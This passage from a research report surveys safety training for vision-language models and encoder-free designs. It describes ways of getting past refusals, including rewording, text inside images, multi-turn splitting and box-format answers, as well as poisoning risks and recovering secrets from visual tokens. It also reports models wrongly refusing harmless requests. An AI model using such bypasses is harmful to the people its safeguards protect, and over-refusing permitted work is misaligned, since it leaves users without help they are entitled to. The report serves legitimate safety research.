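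The side effect also varies between models. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5 stayed helpful after VLGuard training, while InternVL2-8B became noticeably less helpful. The training mix included 5,000 examples from LLaVA's original instruction data, which may have protected LLaVA. In a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking, VLGuard training raised the refusal rate from 21 to 95 per cent on MOSSBench, a test of harmless requests that look sensitive. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures from work by Rong and colleagues.

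### Preference pairs with two pictures

Preference optimisation usually compares two answers to the same request. Wu and colleagues also compare two pictures. Their dataset has 53,101 examples, including 10,115 pairs with identical words where only one picture makes the request unsafe. Qwen3-VL-235B wrote the requests, and an image-editing model made harmless pictures risky or risky pictures harmless. If the edits had only made pictures risky, a model could have learned to refuse whenever a picture looked edited.

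The loss for the two pictures is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y;I,q)-r(y;I',q)\,]\big).$$

Here $y$ is the preferred answer to question $q$ with picture $I$, and $I'$ is the other picture in the pair. As in the earlier preference loss, the score $r$ compares the probability the model gives the answer with the probability a frozen copy gives it. The loss falls when a refusal becomes more likely with the riot picture than with the street party picture, or the reverse for a helpful plan.

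The developers first used 20,000 of the examples for supervised tuning, then the full dataset for preference optimisation. The table shows the average share of unsafe answers across eight tests.

| Model | Before training | After supervised tuning | After preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28.5% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 19.2% | 11.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.0% | 9.5% | 3.7% |

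Supervised tuning made Qwen3-VL-8B slightly less safe, perhaps because the model had already received extensive safety training. Even after preference optimisation, it gave unsafe answers to about a fifth of the requests in a jailbreak test.

Refusals of harmless requests stayed fairly low. Qwen2-VL-7B refused 4.1 per cent of such requests after training on 1,000 preference examples, 8.9 per cent after 20,000 and 6.3 per cent after the full set.

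Wu and colleagues also trained on four other preference datasets, and their own beat the best of these by only 0.8 to 1.4 points on average. All the runs started from a model already tuned on Wu and colleagues' data, so the comparison doesn't show how each dataset would do by itself. They used SingGuard-8B both to judge the final answers and to help identify unsafe training requests, so the tuned models may have learned its standards. The best evidence that the paired pictures help is that removing them gave Qwen2-VL-7B a worse balance between unsafe answers and wrongful refusals.

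### Safety training with text alone

Harmful examples with matching pictures are expensive to collect. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, tested whether text would be enough. They used unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing chosen outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}=-0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}+D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta).$$

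The first term makes harmful answers less likely, and the second makes a fixed refusal more likely. The third keeps the model's predictions on ordinary inputs close to those of a frozen copy.

After this training on text, harmful pictures led to unsafe answers only 0.4 per cent of the time. But when the researchers wrote the harmful request inside a picture, up to 58 to 69 per cent of the suppressed behaviour returned, depending on the model. The training had probably taught the models to react to typed requests without removing what they knew about the subject.

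After safety training on images alone, LLaVA-1.5 still gave unsafe answers to 13.9 per cent of harmful text requests. Balaji and colleagues lowered this to 1.4 per cent by concentrating the training on the parts of the model that most affected transfer between images and text. Their method needs a small set of text examples to choose those parts, but it doesn't train on them. *Words Before Pixels* (2026) tested unlearning on text-only and image-only versions of VLGuard's test examples, and found that it generally worked better on the text. Some of the strongest settings also made the model less useful.

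Written instructions to the model have a similar weakness. In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-CoT, a version of Llama 3.2 Vision 11B that writes out its reasoning. When they told the model that a request was harmful and that it should refuse, unsafe answers to typed requests fell from 55.6 per cent to zero, but unsafe answers to requests written in a picture fell only from 70.1 to 51.5 per cent. LLaVA-CoT uses its reasoning mode only when given an image, which may explain some of the difference.

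### Reasoning before answering

Another approach trains a model to write out why a request is or isn't safe before it answers. The MSR-Align dataset bases this reasoning on a written safety policy. Think-in-Safety uses reasoning written by a stronger model. Yousaf and colleagues trained two models on each dataset and on VLGuard, which has no written reasoning.

They also tested their own method, in which the model writes its own training examples. For each harmful request, it drafts reasoning, revises it with guidance about the harm, and writes a final answer with separate guidance to refuse. For harmless requests, it answers as usual. This method and Think-in-Safety used the same 4,055 requests.

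| Training | LLaVA-CoT: unsafe answers | LLaVA-CoT: wrongful refusals | R1-OneVision: unsafe answers | R1-OneVision: wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 30.7% | 60.3% | 33.4% |
| VLGuard | 0.5% | 93.2% | 0.2% | 85.2% |
| MSR-Align | 11.7% | 59.6% | 6.1% | 62.0% |
| Think-in-Safety | 2.8% | 71.7% | 1.3% | 69.5% |
| Self-written examples | 1.7% | 55.9% | 2.6% | 58.7% |

The signal detection formulas from the previous section can be applied to these figures if every safe answer counts as a refusal. LLaVA-CoT's separation between harmful and harmless requests then rises from 0.3 to 1.1 with VLGuard, 1.3 with Think-in-Safety and 2.0 with self-written examples. These values are rough because some safe answers aren't refusals. They suggest that the training made the model better at telling the requests apart, but also much more willing to refuse in general.

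In one case, after Think-in-Safety training, the model wrongly refused a prompt that combined a picture of a basketball game with the word "Shoot!!" It wrote that the word probably referred to basketball, then refused because the word could have a violent meaning. This problem barely shows up on ordinary benchmarks. The same training lowered LLaVA-CoT's average score on five visual question-answering tests only slightly, from 61.5 to 61.1.

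Yousaf and colleagues argue that imitating another model causes many of these refusals. Models trained on examples they wrote themselves refused less often, which supports this, but they still refused more than half of harmless requests. On MOSSBench, LLaVA-CoT wrongly refused 45.3 per cent of requests with MSR-Align, compared with 54.3 per cent with their method.

Safe reasoning doesn't guarantee a safe answer. When the researchers guided only the reasoning in the self-written examples, LLaVA-CoT still gave unsafe answers 29.9 per cent of the time after training. Adding guidance for the final answer lowered that rate to 1.7 per cent.

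### When the opening word changes

A model can do well on a safety test by learning which words usually come before a refusal. Chen and colleagues found that more than 80 per cent of the harmless requests in VLGuard started with "what", and that only harmful ones started with "share". They reworded test requests to start with one of these words while keeping the meaning.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unsafe answers: original wording | Unsafe answers: starting with "what" | Harmless requests refused: original wording | Harmless requests refused: starting with "share" |
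|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| VLGuard | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| Unlearning | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

The figures for "what" overstate the word's effect, because the researchers tried three rewordings of each request and counted the attack as successful if any worked. This also raised the untrained model's rate. With one rewording, the VLGuard model gave unsafe answers 24.7 per cent of the time, still far above 0.2 per cent. Rewordings that didn't start with "what" had little effect, and hiding "what" from the model made it more likely to refuse. The model had therefore learned to rely partly on the opening word.

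Unlearning is less sensitive to the opening word because it doesn't train the model to give a refusal. The version in the table pushes the model's internal vectors for harmful requests towards a random vector. This makes the model safer without restoring refusals. The model refused only 4.8 per cent of harmful requests and gave irrelevant answers to 94.0 per cent. A user might not realise why the answer is irrelevant.

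Wording also affects refusals beyond VLGuard. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that every model it tested refused harmful requests less often when the wording was more neutral.

### When the answer is a box

Some models can mark part of a picture with a box or a point, which a robot or another program can act on. Shayegani and colleagues asked five models 15,401 harmful questions in two forms, one asking for an answer in words and the other for a box or point. One question asked which object to put on a conveyor belt so that it would roll off and injure someone. A model refused to answer in words but marked an object when asked for a box.

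Every model refused less often, for every kind of harm, when it had to answer by marking the picture instead of in words. On requests from VLSU, a collection in which a harmless picture becomes part of a harmful request, the models refused on average 62.9 per cent of the time when answering in words and 19.4 per cent when answering with a box or point.

The researchers then tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on refusals, together with harmless examples to limit wrongful refusals. They repeated the training, leaving out one of the two forms of safety examples each time. The robot-safety questions didn't appear in the training data.

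| Safety examples used | VLSU refused: words | VLSU refused: box | Robot safety refused: box | Harmless MOSSBench requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.0% | 9.7% | 4.9% | 15.3% |
| Words only | 86.5% | 1.8% | 3.0% | 27.3% |
| Boxes only | 95.6% | 94.2% | 71.3% | 55.0% |
| Both | 92.9% | 96.5% | 68.9% | 24.7% |

Training on examples answered in words made the model safer when it answered in words but less safe when it answered with boxes. Training on examples answered with boxes made it safer in both formats, but when the examples in words were left out, the model refused more than half of the harmless requests on MOSSBench. A developer therefore can't assume that safety training in one answer format will carry over to another.

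VisionReasoner-7B writes out its reasoning before it marks a target in a picture. On questions that invite stereotypes about people, its reasoning supported refusal 64.5 per cent of the time, but it marked a target in more than 99 per cent of cases.

### Unfamiliar pictures, conversations and languages

In the robot-safety test, the model tuned on both kinds of example in the experiment above refused 97.2 per cent of box requests about harming people, but only 59.0 per cent of those about damaging the robot and 64.0 per cent of those about property. Its training carried over to new scenes, but it worked much better for harm to people.

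*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* describes a method for keeping safety training effective when images are noisy. The method tunes only the vision encoder and adds random noise to about 70 per cent of the training images. Training stopped after three passes through the data because it was also making the model less helpful.

A user can split a harmful request across several messages. For example, someone might upload a picture of a building, ask an ordinary question about its entrances, and reveal a harmful purpose several messages later. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) reports that safety training remains fragile when harmful intent is spread over several turns. It also reports wrongful refusals after training. Conversations with several pictures have the same problem, but the results don't show how much each additional picture contributes.

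Language adds another difficulty. Derner and Batistič reported in 2025 that several leading models refused substantially less often when harmful text was written inside an image in a less widely represented language. Such a request differs from typical English safety examples in both language and form, so we can't tell from this result alone how much each matters.

### Can later tuning undo the training?

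A customer may fine-tune a finished model for a narrow task. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B on 1,500 examples with racist answers about people's faces. They then asked it unrelated questions and had another model rate how harmful its answers were from 0 to 100. They kept the worst of three answers to each question.

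The average score rose from 1.4 to 70.7 on questions with pictures and reached 41.2 on text-only questions. With a smaller LoRA update, the scores were 39.1 with pictures and 1.2 without, so a customer who tested only text might not notice the damage. Further training on harmless answers reduced the damage but didn't remove it.

Gulati and Raval also report a score of 39.1 when only a tenth of the examples were harmful. The smaller LoRA update, which was trained entirely on harmful examples, has the same score and margin of error, so one of the two results may be a copying error. The experiment measured harmful answers to ordinary questions, not refusals of harmful requests.

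Harmless tuning data can also weaken refusals, as LLaVA's instruction tuning suggested. The clearest evidence from further tuning of a finished multimodal model involves audio. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tuned three audio models on harmless recordings chosen for their similarity to harmful ones, and the jailbreak success rate rose from below 10 per cent to as much as 87.1 per cent. The models could still detect harmful requests but refused them less often. Harmless images might have a similar effect, but testing this would require tuning a safety-trained image model on them and measuring its refusals before and after.

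Reinforcement learning for visual reasoning may carry a similar risk. If training rewards only correct answers to mathematics problems or chart questions, the model gets no reward for refusing a harmful request. *COSMO-RL* (2025) notes that reasoning models are often less safe than their base models, though this comparison doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of other training.

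Reinforcement learning doesn't have to make a model less safe, because developers can include safety in the rewards. *COSMO-RL* describes training for reasoning, safety and helpfulness together, with safety introduced in stages, and reports improvements in safety and reasoning. *SaFeR-VLM* (2025) also rewards safe reasoning and reports competitive helpfulness.

### What large developers report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often Astra responded safely to forbidden requests that combined text and images. Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and a decline on hateful content wasn't statistically significant. The section on images doesn't report wrongful refusals or describe separate tests for requests with several images, unfamiliar styles or answers given as coordinates. OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra refused fewer harmless requests than earlier models, but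 its description of that test doesn't mention images.

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports safety on image requests as a change of −0.33 percentage points from Gemini 3.0 Pro. The change alone doesn't show how often either model gives unsafe answers. Google also tests safety in several languages and says unjustified refusals remain low.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on single requests, longer conversations and computer-use tasks. It reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest rates of wrongful refusals among the company's recent models. These overall results don't show how adding a picture affects refusals.

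Outside tests give more detail, though on older models. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that all the models became substantially less safe when testers tried to get around their restrictions, even models that had done well on standard tests. In XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, a web summary of the same evaluation, GPT-5.2 did best on standard tests with images, giving safe answers 92.14 per cent of the time. But scores fell as low as 44 per cent on memes, where the harm often depends on cultural knowledge. Models also sometimes presented dangerous details as neutral analysis of a picture.

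Shayegani and colleagues included two commercial models in their test of boxes and points, with reasoning turned off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 93.6 per cent of the VLSU requests when it had to answer in words, but 74.1 per cent when it had to answer with a box or point. On the robot-safety questions, its refusal rate fell from 86.0 to 39.6 per cent. Gemini 3.5 Flash refused at most 7.7 per cent of requests for a box or point on any of the three question sets. Gemini also judged all the models, so its own results still need to be checked by another judge. When the models were told to refuse dangerous or unethical requests, Claude's refusal rate for boxes and points on the robot-safety questions rose from 39.6 to 65.9 per cent, but Gemini's rose only from 3.7 to 11.6 per cent.

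## What changes when vision is trained from the start or the encoder is removed?

Most of the models described so far attach a separate vision encoder to a language model that has already learned from text. Adding images after text training is called late fusion. Developers can instead use early fusion, which mixes images in from the start of training or near it. They can also leave out the encoder and build an encoder-free model, in which the language model receives image patches almost directly.

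Training vision from the start and removing the encoder don't have to go together, as the table shows. People often treat them as one choice, partly because of terminology. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) uses "early fusion" for models in which images and text interact from the first layer, which means models without an encoder. In this report, the term refers only to when vision enters training.

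| Model | When images enter training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | After text training | CLIP |
| Kimi K2.5 | After a long text-only phase, then at a constant rate | Yes, starting from SigLIP's weights |
| Gemma 4 12B | From the start | None |
| NEO, an open research model | After text training | None |

### Mixing images in earlier

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's report on the model, compares three schedules in which visual data makes up a tenth of all training tokens. The early schedule spreads the visual data evenly throughout training, while the late schedule introduces it after 80 per cent of training, in equal parts with text. Early mixing scored higher on all six groups of tests, including reading text in images (65.7 against 61.5) and knowledge tested with text alone (45.5 against 43.1).

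The released model isn't a pure example of early fusion, because Moonshot started from Kimi K2, which had already been trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, and then trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed data.

In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) looked for a formula that predicts the effect of timing. All their models have a SigLIP 2 encoder, so their results don't show what happens when it is removed. They measured next-token loss in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. Lowering the average loss by 0.1 nats makes the correct tokens about 10 per cent more probable on average.

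The total amounts of text and captions are fixed, so a developer who waits longer to add images has to use a higher share of captions afterwards. This moves the losses by

$$\Delta L=\sigma\,B_0\,N^{-\gamma}\,\rho(R)\,\Phi, \qquad \rho(R)=\frac{kR}{kR+(1-R)}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights in the model and $R$ is the share of captions once images have entered training. $\Phi$ grows from 0 towards 1 during that training, and $B_0$ and $k$ are fitted numbers. The sign $\sigma$ is positive for text and negative for captions, so late fusion raises the loss on text and lowers it on captions. The fitted $\gamma$ is 0.5 for captions, so the advantage of late fusion shrinks with the square root of model size. For text it is 0.02, so the increase in loss hardly changes with size.

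The next table shows three of the schedules, each with 56 billion tokens in total.

| Model size | Share of captions once images are added | Caption loss | Text loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 45% (early fusion) | 1.149 | 3.410 |
| 300 million | 78% | 1.049 | 3.534 |
| 300 million | 100% (latest) | 0.990 | 6.314 |
| 1 billion | 45% (early fusion) | 0.966 | 3.026 |
| 1 billion | 78% | 0.903 | 3.159 |
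| 1 billion | 100% (latest) | 0.871 | 5.854 |

In the smaller model, the latest schedule gave a caption loss 0.159 nats lower than early fusion did. The larger model has about 3.3 times as many weights, so the formula predicts an advantage of 0.159 divided by the square root of 3.3, or 0.087. The measured advantage was 0.095. The schedule with 78 per cent captions raised text loss by almost the same amount at both sizes, 0.12 and 0.13 nats. The latest schedule raised it much more, but this is weak evidence about real training because that schedule ends with no text at all, which developers avoid.

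Liew and colleagues directly compared timings at only these two sizes, and the tests behind the size formula stopped at 3.5 billion weights. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights, roughly 300 times as many.

The lower caption loss also didn't lead to better answers. At 1 billion weights, the 78 per cent schedule scored 41.6 per cent on GQA and early fusion scored 41.3; on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning in text, late fusion scored 45.7 per cent and early fusion 48.6. A model that has just trained mostly on web captions probably gets better at imitating their style, which lowers the loss without improving its vision much. Brown and colleagues found a clearer disadvantage to starting with text alone. When they did this for 25 to 75 per cent of training, while keeping the number of captioned images the same, scores on questions about images fell.

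### What replaces the encoder

Gemma 4 12B has no separate vision encoder. It cuts an image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels and turns each patch's 6,912 colour values into a visual token of 3,840 numbers. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* describes this step as a single matrix multiplication with position information and some rescaling. The matrix has about 27 million weights, while the separate encoder in Google's other medium-sized Gemma 4 models has 550 million, according to Google's *Gemma 4 12B: The Developer Guide*. The guide says Google dropped the encoder to reduce delay and simplify memory use. Adept's Fuyu, released in 2023, also projects patches straight into the language model.

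Without an encoder, the language model's own layers have to interpret the patches. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, gave Gemma 4 12B the same photographs with no caption, a correct caption or captions from other photographs. The caption hardly affected the image's vectors through the first 12 of the model's 48 layers, but after that they changed quickly with it. Accuracy on 1,142 questions didn't fall when the researchers ran each question's image, text and sound through the early layers separately and joined them afterwards. Gemma's early layers therefore do much the same job as an encoder, although nobody designed them for it. They still do worse on some standard encoder tests than dedicated encoders with far fewer weights.

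### How much information comes from the image?

A low loss doesn't show that a model uses its images, because it can sometimes guess the answer from the text alone, as with the colour of snow. Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, separate what comes from the image by measuring the loss on the same text three times. The model gets the real image, then the image with its 32-pixel squares shuffled, then a uniform grey image. The visual information gain has two parts:

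$$\text{global}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{shuffled}}, \qquad \text{layout}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{shuffled}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}.$$

A shuffled invoice keeps its colours, amount of ink and pieces of its characters. The global part measures how much these help, and the layout part measures how much their arrangement helps. Reading depends on the order of the characters, so it counts as layout.

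Ge and colleagues trained two versions of a language model with 323 million weights on 40 billion tokens. One had a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, and the other had a single table of weights for the patches. These are the results on document images, in nats:

| Version | Loss, uniform image | Loss, shuffled image | Loss, real image | Global | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | 1.75 | 1.62 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
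| No encoder | 1.62 | 1.58 | 1.52 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Putting an image's squares in the right order, rather than shuffling them, doubles the average probability that the model with an encoder gives each correct token, but raises it by only 6 or 7 per cent in the version without one. The two versions do about equally well on shuffled images, so nearly all the encoder's advantage comes from using the layout. Seeing the document also raised accuracy on the digits in answers from 62.4 to 89.9 per cent with the encoder, while encoder-free models of four sizes gained at most 3.4 points.

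Neither showing the document examples about twice as often nor using smaller patches closed the gap. A randomly initialized encoder of the same design didn't help either, at least over 8 billion tokens.

Larger training runs can close most of the gap. On the same documents, public encoder-free models, including Gemma 4 12B and NEO, scored 0.53 to 0.76 nats of layout information, while recent models with encoders scored 0.65 to 0.82. LLaVA-1.5 has an encoder but scored only 0.19, so an encoder doesn't guarantee good reading. NEO's largest version rose from 0.35 to 0.60 over its three released stages of training. It started from a pretrained language model and used far more images than Ge and colleagues did, so its progress doesn't show which of these differences mattered. Encoder-free models may still have some disadvantage, because a Gemma 4 model with an encoder scored 0.20 nats higher than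 the encoder-free 12B with about the same number of visual tokens.

In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) estimate when encoder-free models catch up with models that have an encoder. At the largest budget tested, the encoder-free models needed about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss on image-text data. The fitted curves meet at about 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, far below the roughly 10²⁵ used for Kimi K2.5, but this point is extrapolated beyond the measured range. The same fits predict that encoder-free models will catch up much later on captions, screenshots and reading than on science questions and charts. This order matches the sizes of the layout gaps that Ge and colleagues measured.

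### Is an encoder useful without its pretraining?

These comparisons favour models with an encoder, because the encoder has already learned from billions of captioned images. Shukor and colleagues removed this advantage by training everything from scratch, in a study of 457 models. They found no inherent advantage for a separate encoder, and the encoder-free models did slightly better at small sizes. Brown and colleagues also trained everything from scratch but reached the opposite conclusion. With a language model of 1.7 billion weights and equal compute, the version with an encoder averaged 44.4 per cent on questions about images, and the encoder-free version averaged 39.0 per cent. Enlarging the encoder-free version's language model by 0.4 billion weights, the size of the encoder, didn't help. Across sizes, encoder-free models needed about three times the compute to match those with an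 encoder.

The difference seems to come mainly from how Shukor and colleagues trained and scored their models. They updated the encoder in much smaller steps than the rest of the model, at a tenth of the usual learning rate or less. Brown and colleagues tried such rates on a model with 1 billion weights:

| Version | Caption loss | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, full learning rate | 1.096 | 36.3% |
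| Encoder, one tenth | 1.211 | 32.8% |
| Encoder, one hundredth | 1.230 | 31.2% |
| No encoder | 1.243 | 31.0% |

At the lowest learning rate, the encoder's advantage almost disappears. Shukor and colleagues also judged their models by average loss across captions, web pages with images, and plain text. An encoder can't improve predictions of plain text, so averaging hides part of its benefit. In one of Brown and colleagues' comparisons, two models had the same average loss but differed by 4.8 points on questions about images. When Brown and colleagues combined the low learning rate with original web captions, as in the earlier study, the encoder-free models had the lower caption loss. Reproducing the opposing result this way is strong evidence for their explanation.

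Their result is also limited because most of the comparisons used small images of 224 by 224 pixels. An encoder-free model with four simple layers for its patches matched the encoder's average score of 40.2 per cent using 640-pixel images, but the encoder had only the smaller images.

The extra weights also don't have to form a separate encoder. Brown and colleagues added 0.4 billion weights that process only visual tokens to the language model's first eight layers, and the score rose from 39.0 to 45.0 per cent. Adding the same number of weights to the last eight layers instead lowered the score to 35.1 per cent. This agrees with Harwath and colleagues' finding that most of Gemma's image-only processing happens in its early layers.

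### What removing the encoder does to security

A model built without a pretrained encoder can't inherit a backdoor from an encoder's weights. The developer still has to trust the image data and, if they start from an existing language model as NEO does, that model too. Some encoder-free models learn partly by imitating a pretrained encoder. If that encoder has a backdoor, the model might not learn it, because clean training images wouldn't contain the trigger, but this needs testing.

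Removing the encoder also removes some protections. When the language model's own layers process images, a developer can't replace a suspect encoder with a trusted copy or a more robust one. The developer also can't freeze the language model to preserve its text behaviour, because its weights have to learn to process images.

An encoder-free model avoids the weaknesses that models share when they use the same encoder. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that one perturbation, computed on a single public encoder, misled both InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which use that encoder with different language models. But if many companies build on the same open encoder-free model, an attacker can use that model to prepare adversarial images instead.

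### Reading secrets from visual tokens

The clearest security comparison between the two designs is about privacy. In the June 2026 tests mentioned at the start, Zhou and colleagues recovered 42 of 48 hidden codes from the visual tokens of Gemma 4 and 46 of 48 from those of Fuyu, but none from three models with encoders. With those three models, the researchers' decoder usually located the code but never read all of it.

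Images are easier to reconstruct from an encoder-free model's tokens because those tokens stay close to the pixels. One matrix multiplication turns a patch into a token, so a decoder can learn to reverse much of it, and each token still corresponds to one place in the image. An encoder mixes information from many patches and keeps mainly what its training rewarded. Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation by changing Gemma's tokens and retraining the decoder after each change.

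| Tokens available to the attacker | Values per image | Codes recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid, 12 by 22 tokens | 1,013,760 | 21 of 24 |
| Full grid, fewer numbers per token | 304,128 | 16 of 24 |
| Half as many columns, 12 by 11 | 506,880 | 0 of 24 |
| Half as many rows and columns, 6 by 11 | 253,440 | 0 of 24 |
| Full grid with random noise | 1,013,760 | 18 of 24 |
| Full grid with values rounded to 3 bits | 1,013,760 | 19 of 24 |

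The number of grid positions matters more than the number of values. The 12 by 11 grid has more values than the second version in the table, but the decoder recovered no complete codes from it. Text runs horizontally, so merging neighbouring columns blurs adjacent characters. A fine grid isn't enough by itself, since Qwen3-VL's encoder produces a 12 by 20 grid before merging and the decoder could rebuild almost nothing from it.

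The study's title overstates the case by calling the encoder a privacy boundary. Models with encoders can read text in pictures, so their visual tokens often contain that text in some form. Someone who stole tokens from an open model such as Qwen3-VL could pass them to its public language model and ask for the text on the page. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this attack because they assume the attacker doesn't have the weights. Their results show that encoder-free tokens are easier to read with a simple decoder, but not that other tokens are safe to share.

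To get the tokens, an attacker needs access to one of the logs, caches, plugins or links listed at the start, and chatting with the model doesn't provide it. An employee might have this access, and so might another customer on poorly isolated shared hardware. The key-value cache is the most practical target, because services often keep it between turns of a conversation. Zhou and colleagues could rebuild the outlines of images from the first layer of Gemma's cache, though deeper layers gave poorer reconstructions. Filtering the model's answers doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker doesn't need them.

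Noise and rounding barely protect the codes, as the table shows. Merging tokens before they leave a trusted system works, but a language model that has to use the merged tokens would find small print harder to read. Encryption, strict access rules and short storage times avoid this problem.

The damage with real documents is less certain. When the researchers applied their decoder to 22 public receipts, invoices and bills without retraining it, they could see the layout and, on one receipt, the word "Received". They didn't report recovering account numbers or other secrets from these pages.

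### Missing comparisons

No published experiment seems to have used adversarial perturbations or jailbreak images to attack comparable models with and without an encoder. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) comes closest. It tests Chameleon, an early-fusion family from Meta, but Chameleon has a separate component that converts each image into 1,024 codes from a fixed list. That conversion blocks the gradients an attacker would normally follow back to the pixels, so the attack has to work around it. Gemma 4 12B has no such step, so gradients can pass directly from its answer to the image, and results from Chameleon may not apply to it.

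The poisoning studies described earlier all used models with encoders, so they don't show whether poisoning an encoder-free model takes more or fewer examples, or whether a trigger learned from images would also affect the model's answers to text.

There also seems to be no direct comparison of refusals. Early fusion might help because the model learns to process images before safety training begins, so later image training is less likely to overwrite its refusals. *Kimi K2.5* reports that, after joint pretraining, supervised tuning on text alone was enough for the model to reason about images and use tools on them. Refusals learned from text might carry over to images too, but visual skills and refusals can behave differently. Brown and colleagues' matched models would suit a direct comparison because they share their data and language model design. Researchers could give each model the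 same safety training on text, then count how often it refuses harmful requests with and without a blank image.
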